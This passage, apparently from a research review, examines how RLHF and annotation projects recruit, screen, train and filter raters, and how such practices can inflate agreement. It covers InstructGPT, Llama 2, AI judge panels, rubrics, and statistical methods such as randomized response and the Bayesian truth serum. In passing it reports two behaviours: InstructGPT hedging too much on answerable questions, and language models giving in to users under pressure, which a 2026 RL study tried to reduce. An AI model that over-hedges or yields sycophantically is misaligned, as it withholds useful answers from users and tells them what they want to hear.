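| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 3.8 | 92% |

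The three leading models came from different companies, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of pairs, and each judge independently picks the worse answer on another 4%. Each judge will appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real mistakes are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference answers, but only on the small models, which made so many mistakes that a few errors in the key had little effect.

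On 300 pairs of answers that tested safety, the same three models matched the reference answers only 71% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. The models may share a standard of safety that differs from the one used for the reference answers. If so, their agreement resembles agreement among human raters with similar politics. Counting their shared departures from the reference answers as errors assumes that the reference answers are right.

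The table also shows that more independent votes do not guarantee better labels. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the three leading models alone were still slightly more accurate. The number of independent votes matters more when a project uses agreement as evidence. In one test, the researchers drew samples of 100 pairs and checked whether the ten small-model judges significantly favoured one set of answers. They found a significant preference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

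In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 AI judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, a much larger gap than Kohli found. The panel still did better than any single judge, and adding another family of models helped more than adding another prompt.

Telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a particular group is not yet a reliable way to widen a pool of raters. When Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model on the DIVE images, the correlation between the model's scores and those of the group it was meant to represent rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Even then, the model missed most of the differences people saw between images. A current leading model might do better.

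### What counts as a wider pool

How wide a pool of raters needs to be depends on what the labels are for. If a company wants moderators to apply its policy consistently, it should test the labels with trained moderators at another site who have never discussed cases with the original team. Their ages and ethnicities matter less, because they are not supposed to give their own opinions. But if the company wants to know whether the policy protects its users, it needs ratings from those users, including the people abusive posts target.

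For a question about what readers find offensive, the pool should include people who know the dialect and hold a range of views on free speech and prejudice. A project would learn more from a few questions about those views, asked after the rating so that they don't influence it, than from age and gender alone. Questions with a correct answer need raters who know different things, since adding ten more who have never heard a local slur will not help to identify it. A panel of AI judges needs models that make different errors, which a project can estimate by testing candidates on items with carefully checked answers. Choosing models from different companies is not enough, and the panel may need some people too.

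A varied pool can still produce uniform panels. If 13% of raters are Black and each item goes to five raters at random, about half of the items will have no Black rater. Sap and colleagues avoided this in a second study by assigning two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters to each post. Even then, the two Black raters lose a majority vote if the other four disagree with them. A project that wants their view to count has to either decide how much weight to give it, which Gordon and colleagues' software makes explicit through its juries, or publish how the raters split instead of a single label.

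Widening the pool of raters usually lowers agreement on contested items, which gives teams a reason to avoid it. DIVE's overall agreement of 0.24 is below all the usual cutoffs. A team that must reach 0.667 before it can publish could do so more easily by hiring raters similar to those who already agree.

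## How RLHF projects hire, train and check raters

A project that trains a chatbot on human feedback can produce artificial agreement in all these ways at once. It recruits from a limited pool, teaches raters its rules, shows them approved answers, and may drop people or ratings that do not fit. Developers' documents show where each step happens. The most detailed ones date from 2019 to 2023, so they describe the method's beginnings better than current practice.

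### Recruitment and entry tests

Someone who applies to rate chatbot answers will probably deal with a vendor or a freelance platform rather than the company that makes the chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors this way to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters were under 35.

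OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared these judgements with their own. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. Candidates then listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked for this list because it wanted a team that could recognise such speech for many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographics.

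Meta used four tests to select raters for Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). The first and last mainly measured language and writing skills. The second had 42 questions about sensitive topics and ranking answers, with two writing tasks. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers that Meta's team had already judged.

For *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) hired people to help build a Chinese-language test of how AI models handle everyday moral dilemmas. Candidates needed a master's degree, familiarity with diverse value systems and "no obvious value biases". They then took a theory exam and labelled 50 samples, and the project compared their labels with experts' answers.

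| Project | What candidates had to match | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Researchers' flags for sensitive text, and their rankings of answers | About 75% on each, applied flexibly |
| Llama 2, second test | Meta's criteria | 80% |
| Llama 2, third test | Team members' preferences | More than 26 of 31 |
| D2VBench | Experts' labels | Kappa of 0.75 |

These tests detect careless candidates but can also exclude careful ones. Someone who matched Meta's team on 26 questions but had different tastes on the other five would fail the third test. The requirement about value biases is harder to defend, because nobody can recognise a biased view of a moral dilemma without assuming which views are unbiased. Hao and colleagues do not describe a separate test for these biases.

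Raters who pass a test with a 75% pass mark can still disagree with each other often. If two raters each match the researchers on 75% of two-way choices, and their disagreements with the researchers are independent, they match each other on only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). At 27 of 31, the lowest passing score on Meta's third test, the same calculation gives about 78%. If the raters tend to disagree with the researchers on the same items, they will match each other more often.

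In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic "did not filter workers based on agreement", according to a company statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what five AI companies publish about their methods. Anthropic mostly hired experienced workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, preferred the most prolific ones, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hoped that varied judgements would make up for less checking. But it left out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, which would remove many close calls.

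According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to assess, or they can supply evidence the designers lack. If OpenAI wanted raters to extend its researchers' judgement, it made sense to test whether they agreed with the researchers. But if a project wants to learn what other people think, the same test excludes some of the people who disagree with the researchers, so the project never collects their views.

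### Training and calibration

Once hired, the translator has to learn what the project means by a better answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project, shows how a few people's understanding of a task can spread through a large workforce. The researchers wanted a language model to write cheerful continuations of stories and to summarise texts. They gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It used these items as gold questions to test a larger group of freelancers and removed those who did badly, so freelancers had to match people who had learned the task from the researchers' description.

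This procedure has an advantage over gold questions that staff answer by themselves, because it drops items on which the trusted raters disagree. But those raters had all taken the same lesson. If the lesson settled a point on which other readers would differ, the raters would agree on it, and that point could still end up in a gold question.

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version in unusual detail. Six Polish institutions built a family of language models and collected their own preference data. About 40% of the raters already worked on the project. The project chose the rest from 70 applicants, partly for consistency with its reference ratings. Before starting, each rater judged 100 items with reference answers, received individual feedback and joined group discussions of mistakes and difficult cases. Only raters whose agreement with the experts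 then reached a threshold could continue.

Hao and colleagues went further, letting trainees repeat the practice rounds until their answers were consistent enough. A trainee who passes on the third attempt may have finally understood the task, or may have worked out which answers the experts wanted. The final score is the same either way, so anyone who wants to measure how much the training changed trainees' answers should keep the answers from the first attempt.

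Guidelines also tell raters what to do when two good qualities conflict. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies raters, first says the project's goal is to understand which responses "people prefer to see from the model, and why". It then tells raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. The goal calls for descriptive annotation, but the ranking rule is prescriptive. A rater who cares most about accuracy has to put a more helpful but less accurate answer first, and the dataset will record this as a preference.

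Under the template, raters explain each ranking in writing, including any trade-offs. A project that keeps these explanations can see which rankings came from the prescribed order. But the template is only an example for clients to adapt, so it does not show what any client told its raters.

While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in most cases. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, raters who follow the instructions will agree perfectly at both stages, even though they all choose the more helpful answer for the training data and the safer one for the evaluation.

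Ouyang and colleagues suspect that telling raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty helped make InstructGPT hedge too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Raters probably chose hedged answers because the guidelines favoured them, and the reward model learned to favour them too.

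### Production and review

The project keeps checking the translator's work after she starts rating answers for pay. In the 2019 project, Scale mixed gold questions with ordinary ones, and at first freelancers could not tell them apart. But as training changed the model's writing, the ordinary questions began to look different, so an observant freelancer could have worked carefully only on the gold questions.

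An earlier version of the task asked for scores from 1 to 10, which gave raters another way to pass the filter. Ziegler and colleagues noted that simple strategies could fool it if most scores were 7 or 8. A rater who always answered 7 or 8 would have looked consistent with the other raters.

All this checking did not produce close agreement. According to the paper's appendix, two raters picking the best of four texts chose the same one 38% of the time for story continuations and 46% for summaries. (The main text gives the same figures for agreement between raters and authors.) Random choices would match 25% of the time. Two authors agreed with each other on about 62% of continuations and 61% of summaries.

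Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters' labels were lower in quality than their own. The authors may well have been more careful, but they had also designed the task together, so some of their closer agreement with each other could have come from shared assumptions that they never wrote down.

Raters can also share a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccuracy in summaries but did not mention copying, and some raters seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who had trained it, because those raters would approve of whatever it had learned from their habits.

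Projects may give the most contested items to the narrowest group of raters. In the Polish project, only staff of one institute who had extra training rated controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts. This protected outside raters from distressing material and gave the prompts to people with relevant expertise, but it also meant that one institute's staff made all the judgements on the questions that most divide the Polish public. Raters could also skip ambiguous items, up to a limit of 40% in ranking tasks. If they mainly skipped items on which they would have disagreed, measured agreement would rise even though nobody had deleted a rating.

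After rating, reviewers at Meta checked written examples against the guidelines and approved, edited or rejected them. Meta also excluded safety comparisons in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Touvron and colleagues justify this by saying they believe people will also prefer safer responses.

The filter removes the evidence that could have tested this belief. Even if 40 of 100 raters preferred the unsafe answer, the reward model would be trained on a seemingly unanimous preference for the safe one. Meta may have good reasons to want the safe answer to win every time, but the data then reflect Meta's policy rather than the raters' preferences. Touvron and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they left out.

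Many projects never find out how much their raters disagree. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each comparison for most of the InstructGPT data. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, so a single ranking of nine answers without ties could add 36 comparisons to the training data that reflected only one person's taste.

### InstructGPT's screened and unscreened raters

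If entry tests always made raters more alike, InstructGPT's screened raters should have agreed with one another more than unscreened raters did. For comparison, OpenAI had a second group from the same vendors that took no screening test and produced no training data. OpenAI also tested how well reward models could predict the judgements of raters whose data they had not been trained on.

| Measurement | Result |
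|---|---|
| Agreement between screened raters | 72.6% |
| Agreement between unscreened raters | 77.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy for raters it had learned from | 72.4% |
| Reward model's accuracy for raters it had not learned from | 69.6% |

The unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did. The margins of error are about 1.5 points for the screened group and 1.3 for the unscreened one, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Choosing raters partly for their agreement with researchers evidently does not guarantee that they will agree with each other. The screening may even have lowered agreement, because OpenAI also looked for people who could recognise what might offend different groups, and they may notice more to disagree about.

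But screening may still have affected what raters preferred. Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether both groups judged the same items. Most of the training comparisons were between answers from similar models, while an evaluation can compare very different models, which makes the better answer easier to pick. Touvron and colleagues found that raters agreed more when two answers were more distinct. The unscreened raters could also have agreed more because they relied on the same shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer.

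The comparison also cannot show the effects of anything the two groups had in common. Both came through the same vendors, worked for pay and presumably followed OpenAI's written instructions. A better test would randomly assign applicants from one pool to screening or no screening, then give everyone the same answers to compare.

The researchers divided "our labelers" into five groups, trained a reward model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out groups, which shows that the models had mostly learned preferences the team shared rather than individual quirks. All five groups apparently came from the screened team, so the figures don't seem to measure how well the models predict unscreened raters' preferences.

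Predicting a held-out group's choices does not show where the shared preferences came from. If OpenAI had told everyone to choose the longer answer, a reward model trained on four groups would have learned that rule and predicted the fifth group's choices just as well. In the variance model, testing on new members of the same team reveals the effect of *u*, each rater's own view, but cannot separate *s* from *d*. The contractors also shared a chat room where they could ask the researchers about difficult cases, which would have added to *d*.

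The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did, so the improvement was not just a matter of the screened team's taste. But the comparison was easy, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user had asked. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. People with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better and still disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

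### From comparisons to rubrics

Comparisons work less well when judging an answer takes specialist knowledge. Since 2025, developers and vendors have increasingly used *rubrics*, lists of things that a good answer to a particular prompt should include or avoid. Experts write the list, and an AI model usually checks each answer against it. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades answers in 5,000 health conversations this way, using criteria that 262 physicians helped write. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as the reward for training a model.

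With a rubric, one person or a few people decide what matters, and the graders only check whether each response includes it. Suppose a user asks whether a mild headache is a reason to see a doctor, and an expert writes eight criteria, six of which reward naming a possible cause or warning sign. Graders will agree almost perfectly that a long answer beats a two-line reassurance, even if half of the expert's colleagues would have recommended the two lines. The graders' agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but the experts would still disagree about which criteria to include.

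D2VBench tests models on dilemmas, each with four possible courses of action. In one dilemma, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on the family's most toxic products, while his father and his competitors oppose any change. Two annotators write scoring points for each action, such as consequences or risks that a thoughtful person would mention, and an expert finalises the list, which has about 13 points on average. The model answers freely, and two AI judges decide which actions its answer matches and count how many of those actions' points it covers.

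Hao and colleagues tried five AI models as judges and kept two, partly because their scores were nearly identical and their rankings matched. They then cited the two judges' similar rankings as a sign that the evaluation is robust. Since this agreement helped decide which judges they kept, it isn't independent evidence that the judges are right.

Other evidence supported the choice of judges. The researchers examined samples and found that two of the rejected judges had overlooked points in the answers and the third had invented some. On 500 answers, the chosen judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the type of point. But the people were counting the same points, so the correlation shows that the judges could apply the rubric, not that other people would have written a similar one.

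For each dilemma, annotators also marked the action that best fits "universal values", which the paper defines as values that people recognise across countries and cultures. Because the annotators qualified by matching experts' answers, their agreement cannot show that these values are universal. Hao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that an entirely Chinese-language dataset cannot support conclusions about other cultures. The marked action counts 1.5 times as much as the others in the score. Changing this weight to anything from 1.1 to 1.9 hardly affected the ranking of the eight models tested, which depends much more on the scoring points themselves.

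Rubrics have a clear advantage over comparisons because they put the reasons in writing, so a critic can object to a particular criterion. A project could ask a second expert to write a rubric without seeing the first, then test whether both rubrics favour the same answers. This would measure whether the experts agree about what matters, which agreement among graders using the same rubric does not show.

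### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* examined documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba up to mid-2025. Most of the information about raters came from the early projects, including InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 work and Llama 2. Later documents mainly reported new capabilities and test results.

From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI published nothing further about hiring raters. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with several data-work platforms, and it lists the kinds of tasks involved. Google mentions considering diversity in gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects but does not specify whether these include preference ratings. Meta refers only to human-generated data from vendors in its description of Llama 4. Alibaba lists the criteria its labelling should follow but does not say who applied them.

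The companies behind these newer models have not published their entry tests or pass marks, how many applicants failed, their full guidelines, how many ratings they discarded, or how often raters disagreed before any filtering. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies still select raters for agreement with staff, as OpenAI and Meta once did. The internal documents that Cox obtained for 404 Media show how some of OpenAI's contractors check one another for AI use, but they do not supply this missing information.

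Even developers may not have all of this information. In 2019, Scale discarded work from raters who failed its checks and, according to Ziegler and colleagues, did not normally share such details with customers. A developer that receives only the remaining ratings cannot calculate what agreement was before the vendor removed raters.

Academic projects have similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of research on language processing from 2018 to 2025, found that papers often report where raters came from and their expertise, but report much less about training, qualification tests, pay, location and how the project resolved disagreements. NVIDIA's figures for agreement before and after filtering HelpSteer2 are a rare exception. Even the Polish project, which describes its recruitment and training step by step, does not state the level of agreement its raters had to reach before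 starting.

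## Detecting it by changing one condition at a time

A project can find out how much of its raters' agreement is artificial by dividing them into two groups at random, giving both groups the same items, and changing one condition for one group, such as the length of the guidelines. Because the groups are random, that change must have caused any difference in agreement that is too large to be luck.

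### Designing the comparison

Each cause of artificial agreement has its own version of this test.

| Cause | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | One-sentence definition | Full guidelines |
| Examples | None | The project's usual examples |
| Cost of dissent | Fixed pay | Pay depends on matching others |
| Suggested answers | Hidden | Shown beside each item |
| Choice of raters | All applicants | Only applicants who pass the entry test |

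Nothing else should differ between the groups. The hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues came close, but it also told only one group to disregard their feelings. Each rater should work under only one condition, because people can't forget guidelines they have already read. Schroeder and colleagues assigned raters this way in their test of suggested labels.

*Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) describes further precautions. Five labelling providers annotated the same images using a short text as instructions, then a longer text, then the longer text with pictures. New people did the work each time, and the researchers refused to answer questions about the instructions because an answer could have given one provider an advantage. They left at least ten days between versions and started with the least informative, so that details from the fuller instructions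 could not leak into earlier rounds. But with this order, anything else that changed between rounds would look like an effect of the instructions. Running all the versions at once with random assignment avoids that problem, provided the groups don't talk to each other.

Some tests need more than one comparison group. If raters agree more after seeing examples of ambiguous images, they may have learned how to settle ambiguous cases, or any examples might have helped them understand the task. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) therefore compared ambiguous examples with both randomly chosen examples and no examples. Only nine people worked under each condition, enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

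Changing a single instruction can affect both the average answer and the spread. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), two groups rated the harm in the same 30 items on a five-point scale, and one group received an instruction meant to elicit their lived experience. That group's average harm rating was 3.12, against 2.78 for the control group. Its labels also varied more, with an average entropy of 2.05 bits per item against 1.88. About 0.05 of that 0.17-bit gap may come from group size. The instructed group had 60 people and the control group had 44, so items received about 20 and 15 ratings on average, and entropy tends to come out higher when there are more ratings.

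### Testing several conditions together

Suppose a project has 480 raters to test all five conditions in the table. It could use a baseline group and five others that each differ from it in one condition, with 80 raters per group. A *factorial design* instead combines the conditions in every possible way. Five conditions with two options each make 32 combinations (2⁵), with 15 raters in each. Half the raters then have full guidelines and half have the short definition, and the other four conditions are balanced between the halves. Every comparison is between two groups of 240 raters instead of two groups of 80, which cuts the margin of error by about 40%.

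The factorial design also reveals *interactions*, where the effect of one condition depends on another. For example, showing the suggestion "harmless" might raise the share of raters who choose it by 5 percentage points under fixed pay, but by 20 points if pay depends on matching others, because raters can use the suggestion to guess what their colleagues will choose. A project that pays for matching but tests suggestions only under fixed pay would miss most of their effect. Interactions are harder to measure, because in this design the margin of error for the 15-point difference between the two effects is twice that for the average effect of suggestions.

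Reiter and colleagues tested 12 designs for AI raters this way. Presenting tweets in batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech in three of the seven models and lowered it in the other four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Asking the models for their confidence also raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

The researchers also calculated how much the choice of design and model added to the uncertainty. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives the share of offensive tweets a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. Including the variation between runs, designs and models widens the margin to 12.8 points.

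### Error bars for items and raters

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the project counts every rating as independent evidence. Suppose 40 raters in each group label the same 200 comments, for 8,000 ratings per group, and about half of the ratings are "insult". If the ratings were independent, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But a strict rater is strict on all 200 comments, so the ratings are not independent. If the share of comments that each rater calls insults has a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is about 6.6 points. A difference of 3 points or more would then appear by chance in over a third of experiments where the condition had no effect.

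The choice of comments also adds uncertainty. Full guidelines may change many answers about sarcasm and almost none about plain abuse, so another 200 comments could show a larger or smaller effect. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), researchers in survey design and educational testing commonly report variation between respondents but not between items, whereas many who evaluate AI models assume one correct label per item and ignore variation between raters.

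One solution is to resample both the comments and the raters. A computer draws 200 comments at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws 40 raters from each group in the same way, keeps their answers to the drawn comments, and recalculates the difference between the groups. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range of plausible differences.

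*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adapts this procedure to datasets in which raters judged different items. One version draws raters separately for each item from the people who judged it. Another version, for projects where the same people judged a whole batch, draws items and raters within each batch. The batch version is better when the data allow it, because drawing raters separately for each item treats a strict rater's answers as if they came from different people.

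Resampling raters inflates measured agreement, because the computer can draw the same rater twice and a rater always agrees with themselves. If true agreement is 70%, these pairs add less than one percentage point with 40 raters but six with five, so the calculation should leave them out.

Resampling cannot make up for a poor design. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends having raters judge many of the same items and collecting some judgements more than once. With few raters, few repeats and little overlap, a statistical model may be unable to separate the effects of strict raters, difficult items and occasional mistakes.

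### Whether the majority answer changes

A fall in agreement does not by itself show how the condition affected the ratings. Suppose a project shortens its guidelines and gets these results for two comments.

| | "Harmless" with full guidelines | "Harmless" with short guidelines | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 92% | 75% | Falls from 85% to 63% |
| Comment 2 | 92% | 25% | Falls from 85% to 63% |

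The majority answer for the first comment stays the same, which suggests that the full guidelines mainly reduced noise. Most raters now give the opposite answer for the second comment, so the full guidelines must have produced the original one. An agreement coefficient would not show this difference.

Either reading could be wrong. The extra raters who call the first comment an insult may be confused, or they may hold a minority view that the full guidelines suppressed. An answer that came from the guidelines may also be correct, for example if the guidelines explained a slur the raters didn't know.

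A small panel's majority answer can also change by chance. If 55% of all possible raters call a comment harmless, two panels of five will reach opposite verdicts about 48% of the time under identical conditions. A project should run two groups under the same condition and count how often their majorities differ. A changed condition shows evidence of an effect only if majorities differ more often than that. Kern and colleagues' comparison of layouts had no duplicate group.

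If removing a condition makes no difference, the raters may still share some other influence. For example, an experiment that changes only the guidelines cannot show the effect of recruiting only university graduates if both groups consist of graduates.

### Answers that nobody can trace

Raters may keep giving the expected answer after a project stops scoring them, because they suspect it is still keeping track. Survey researchers can estimate how many people hold a view without identifying them.

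The statistician Stanley Warner proposed one of these, *randomised response*, in 1965. Suppose researchers want to know how many raters disagree with an official label. Each rater privately checks the last digit of a banknote's serial number, then answers truthfully if it is between 0 and 6 and gives the opposite answer if it is 7, 8 or 9. Raters therefore tell the truth with probability 0.7, but the researchers can't tell which of them did.

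If *t* is the true share of raters who disagree, the share who say they disagree is

0.7*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed share + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4

If 46% of raters say they disagree, the estimated share who really do is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 40%. If only 10% disagreed when the project asked openly, about 30% of raters were hiding their disagreement. No single answer reveals a rater's view with certainty, because a rater who says "disagree" has a 39% chance of agreeing with the label.

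The added noise makes the estimate less precise. With 400 raters, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, and matching the precision of honest direct answers would take about six and a half times as many people. The method also requires raters to follow the instructions. If a tenth of them distrust the procedure and always say "agree", the estimate drops from 40% to about 29%. Careless raters can raise the estimate. If nobody disagrees but a quarter of raters answer at random, 35% will say "disagree", and the formula will give an estimate of 12.5% hidden dissent. The project can check for this by using the same procedure on an item that nobody disputes, where the estimate should be close to zero.

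A *list experiment* hides individual answers without a banknote. One random group sees four harmless statements, such as "I usually work in the morning", and reports only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I have submitted labels I disagreed with to protect my score". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, an estimated 30% of raters have done so. This estimate is again imprecise, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points if each group has 200 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 1. The harmless statements also need careful choice, because a rater who reports "five" reveals the sensitive answer.

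### Predicting other raters' answers

Instead of hiding raters' answers, a project can change what it pays for. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The Bayesian truth serum then rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. A rater who gives answer *k* receives

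score = log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the share of raters who gave answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *p*ⱼ is this rater's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The sum, taken over all possible answers, rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right. The first term rewards the answer itself. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half of the group give a particular answer. If the group had predicted 25% on average, the first term is log 2, or 0.69. If the group had predicted 75%, it is −0.41.

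This can protect minority views because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites extensive psychological research showing that people who endorse an answer expect more people to agree with it than those who don't endorse it. Suppose raters who favour A expect 80% of the group to say A, raters who favour B expect only 60% to say A, and each side knows what the other predicts. The table shows the first term of the score if a rater's own expectations turn out to be right.

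| Rater's own view | Score for answering A | Score for answering B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| B | −0.17 | 0.42 |

The rater who favours B knows she is probably in the minority, so paying her to match others would push her towards A. Under Prelec's formula, she does better by answering B, because she expects more support for B than the group as a whole has predicted.

The proof that honest answers score best depends on strong assumptions. Raters must start from the same beliefs about how opinion divides, update them rationally in light of their own view, and expect others to answer honestly. The group must also be large enough that no single answer affects the totals. The earlier pair of raters, who held opposite views but both expected 70% of people to say A, would break these assumptions. The method also has other equilibria, so raters could settle on dishonest answers. *Mechanisms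 for belief elicitation without ground truth* adds that the method works only for questions with fixed categories and needs at least 16 responses, many more than the three or five ratings that labelling projects usually collect per item.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the formula in a two-by-two factorial experiment. It asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which did not exist. In one group, the third with the highest truth serum scores earned $25 each, while in the other, a random third did. Within each group, some participants also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Participants rewarded for their truth serum scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the others and about as many real ones, even when they were also paid per claimed item. The effect was larger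 with the per-item payment than without it.

They had also told these participants that the scoring rewarded honesty, which alone might have changed their behaviour. But in another of their experiments, people who received such payments without an explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Invented names make dishonesty easy to measure, but they don't show how well the method works for opinions about contested items. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports mixed results for questions about what people would pay. In one study, truth serum instructions removed the bias for only one of the goods tested.

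*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the score to train a language model to stop giving in to users. It treated several of the model's answers to one question as a group of raters. The share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%. A simpler scheme that also gave rare answers a higher reward but used no predictions had a similar effect, so the extra reward for rarity may have mattered more than Prelec's exact formula.

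Predictions can also reveal conformity without any payment. Suppose randomised response suggests that 40% of raters privately disagree with a label, but only 10% submit a different one. If raters predict on average that 12% of their colleagues disagree, they have apparently mistaken one another's public answers for private views, and each dissenter may feel almost alone. The gap between 40% and 12% does not prove that dissenters stayed silent because they felt alone, since people can misjudge their colleagues for other reasons. It would help to ask raters separately how many colleagues privately disagree and how many will submit a different label. Raters who predict 35% for the first question and 10% for the second know that others are holding back.

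### Asking the same rater again

All these methods assume that raters have a view to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated political questions months or years later. Survey researchers call such answers, given by people with no real opinion, *non-attitudes*. Artificial agreement is easy to produce among these people because they have little reason to resist a suggestion or a rule.

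*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for unstable answers from raters in two datasets of human feedback. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot answers during conversations. The researchers used software that measures similarity in meaning to find 683 pairs of similar exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

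That percentage depends heavily on which pairs count. It was 55% in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but far more pairs. Similar prompts can also receive different answers, which a rater should score differently. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. The researchers therefore studied the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same, and sorted them by likely cause.

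| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a user's political statement scored 63 and 85 |

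The greeting is a strong example because a rater with any stable standard should not use the whole scale for the same three sentences of small talk. But the classification depends on the researchers' opinion of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. They count large differences on greetings as non-attitudes, although the rater may have been careless or reacting to the rest of the conversation. All 44 cases were chosen because the scores differed, so the table does not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

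The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100, with an example at each end of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning.

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
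|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one reactor request and 0 to the other. The app pair is the most convincing evidence of unstable judgement, because the averages are nearly equal while individual raters' scores differed in both directions. In the reactor pair, the averages differed by 14.9 points. Raters may have thought that "ignoring alarms" made one request more dangerous, in which case the two were not equivalent. If they were equivalent, the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, and that shift would count towards *d* in the variance model.

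In the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be more harmful than the other, but raters scored it at least 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which request in the others was worse, so another researcher's judgments could change these figures.

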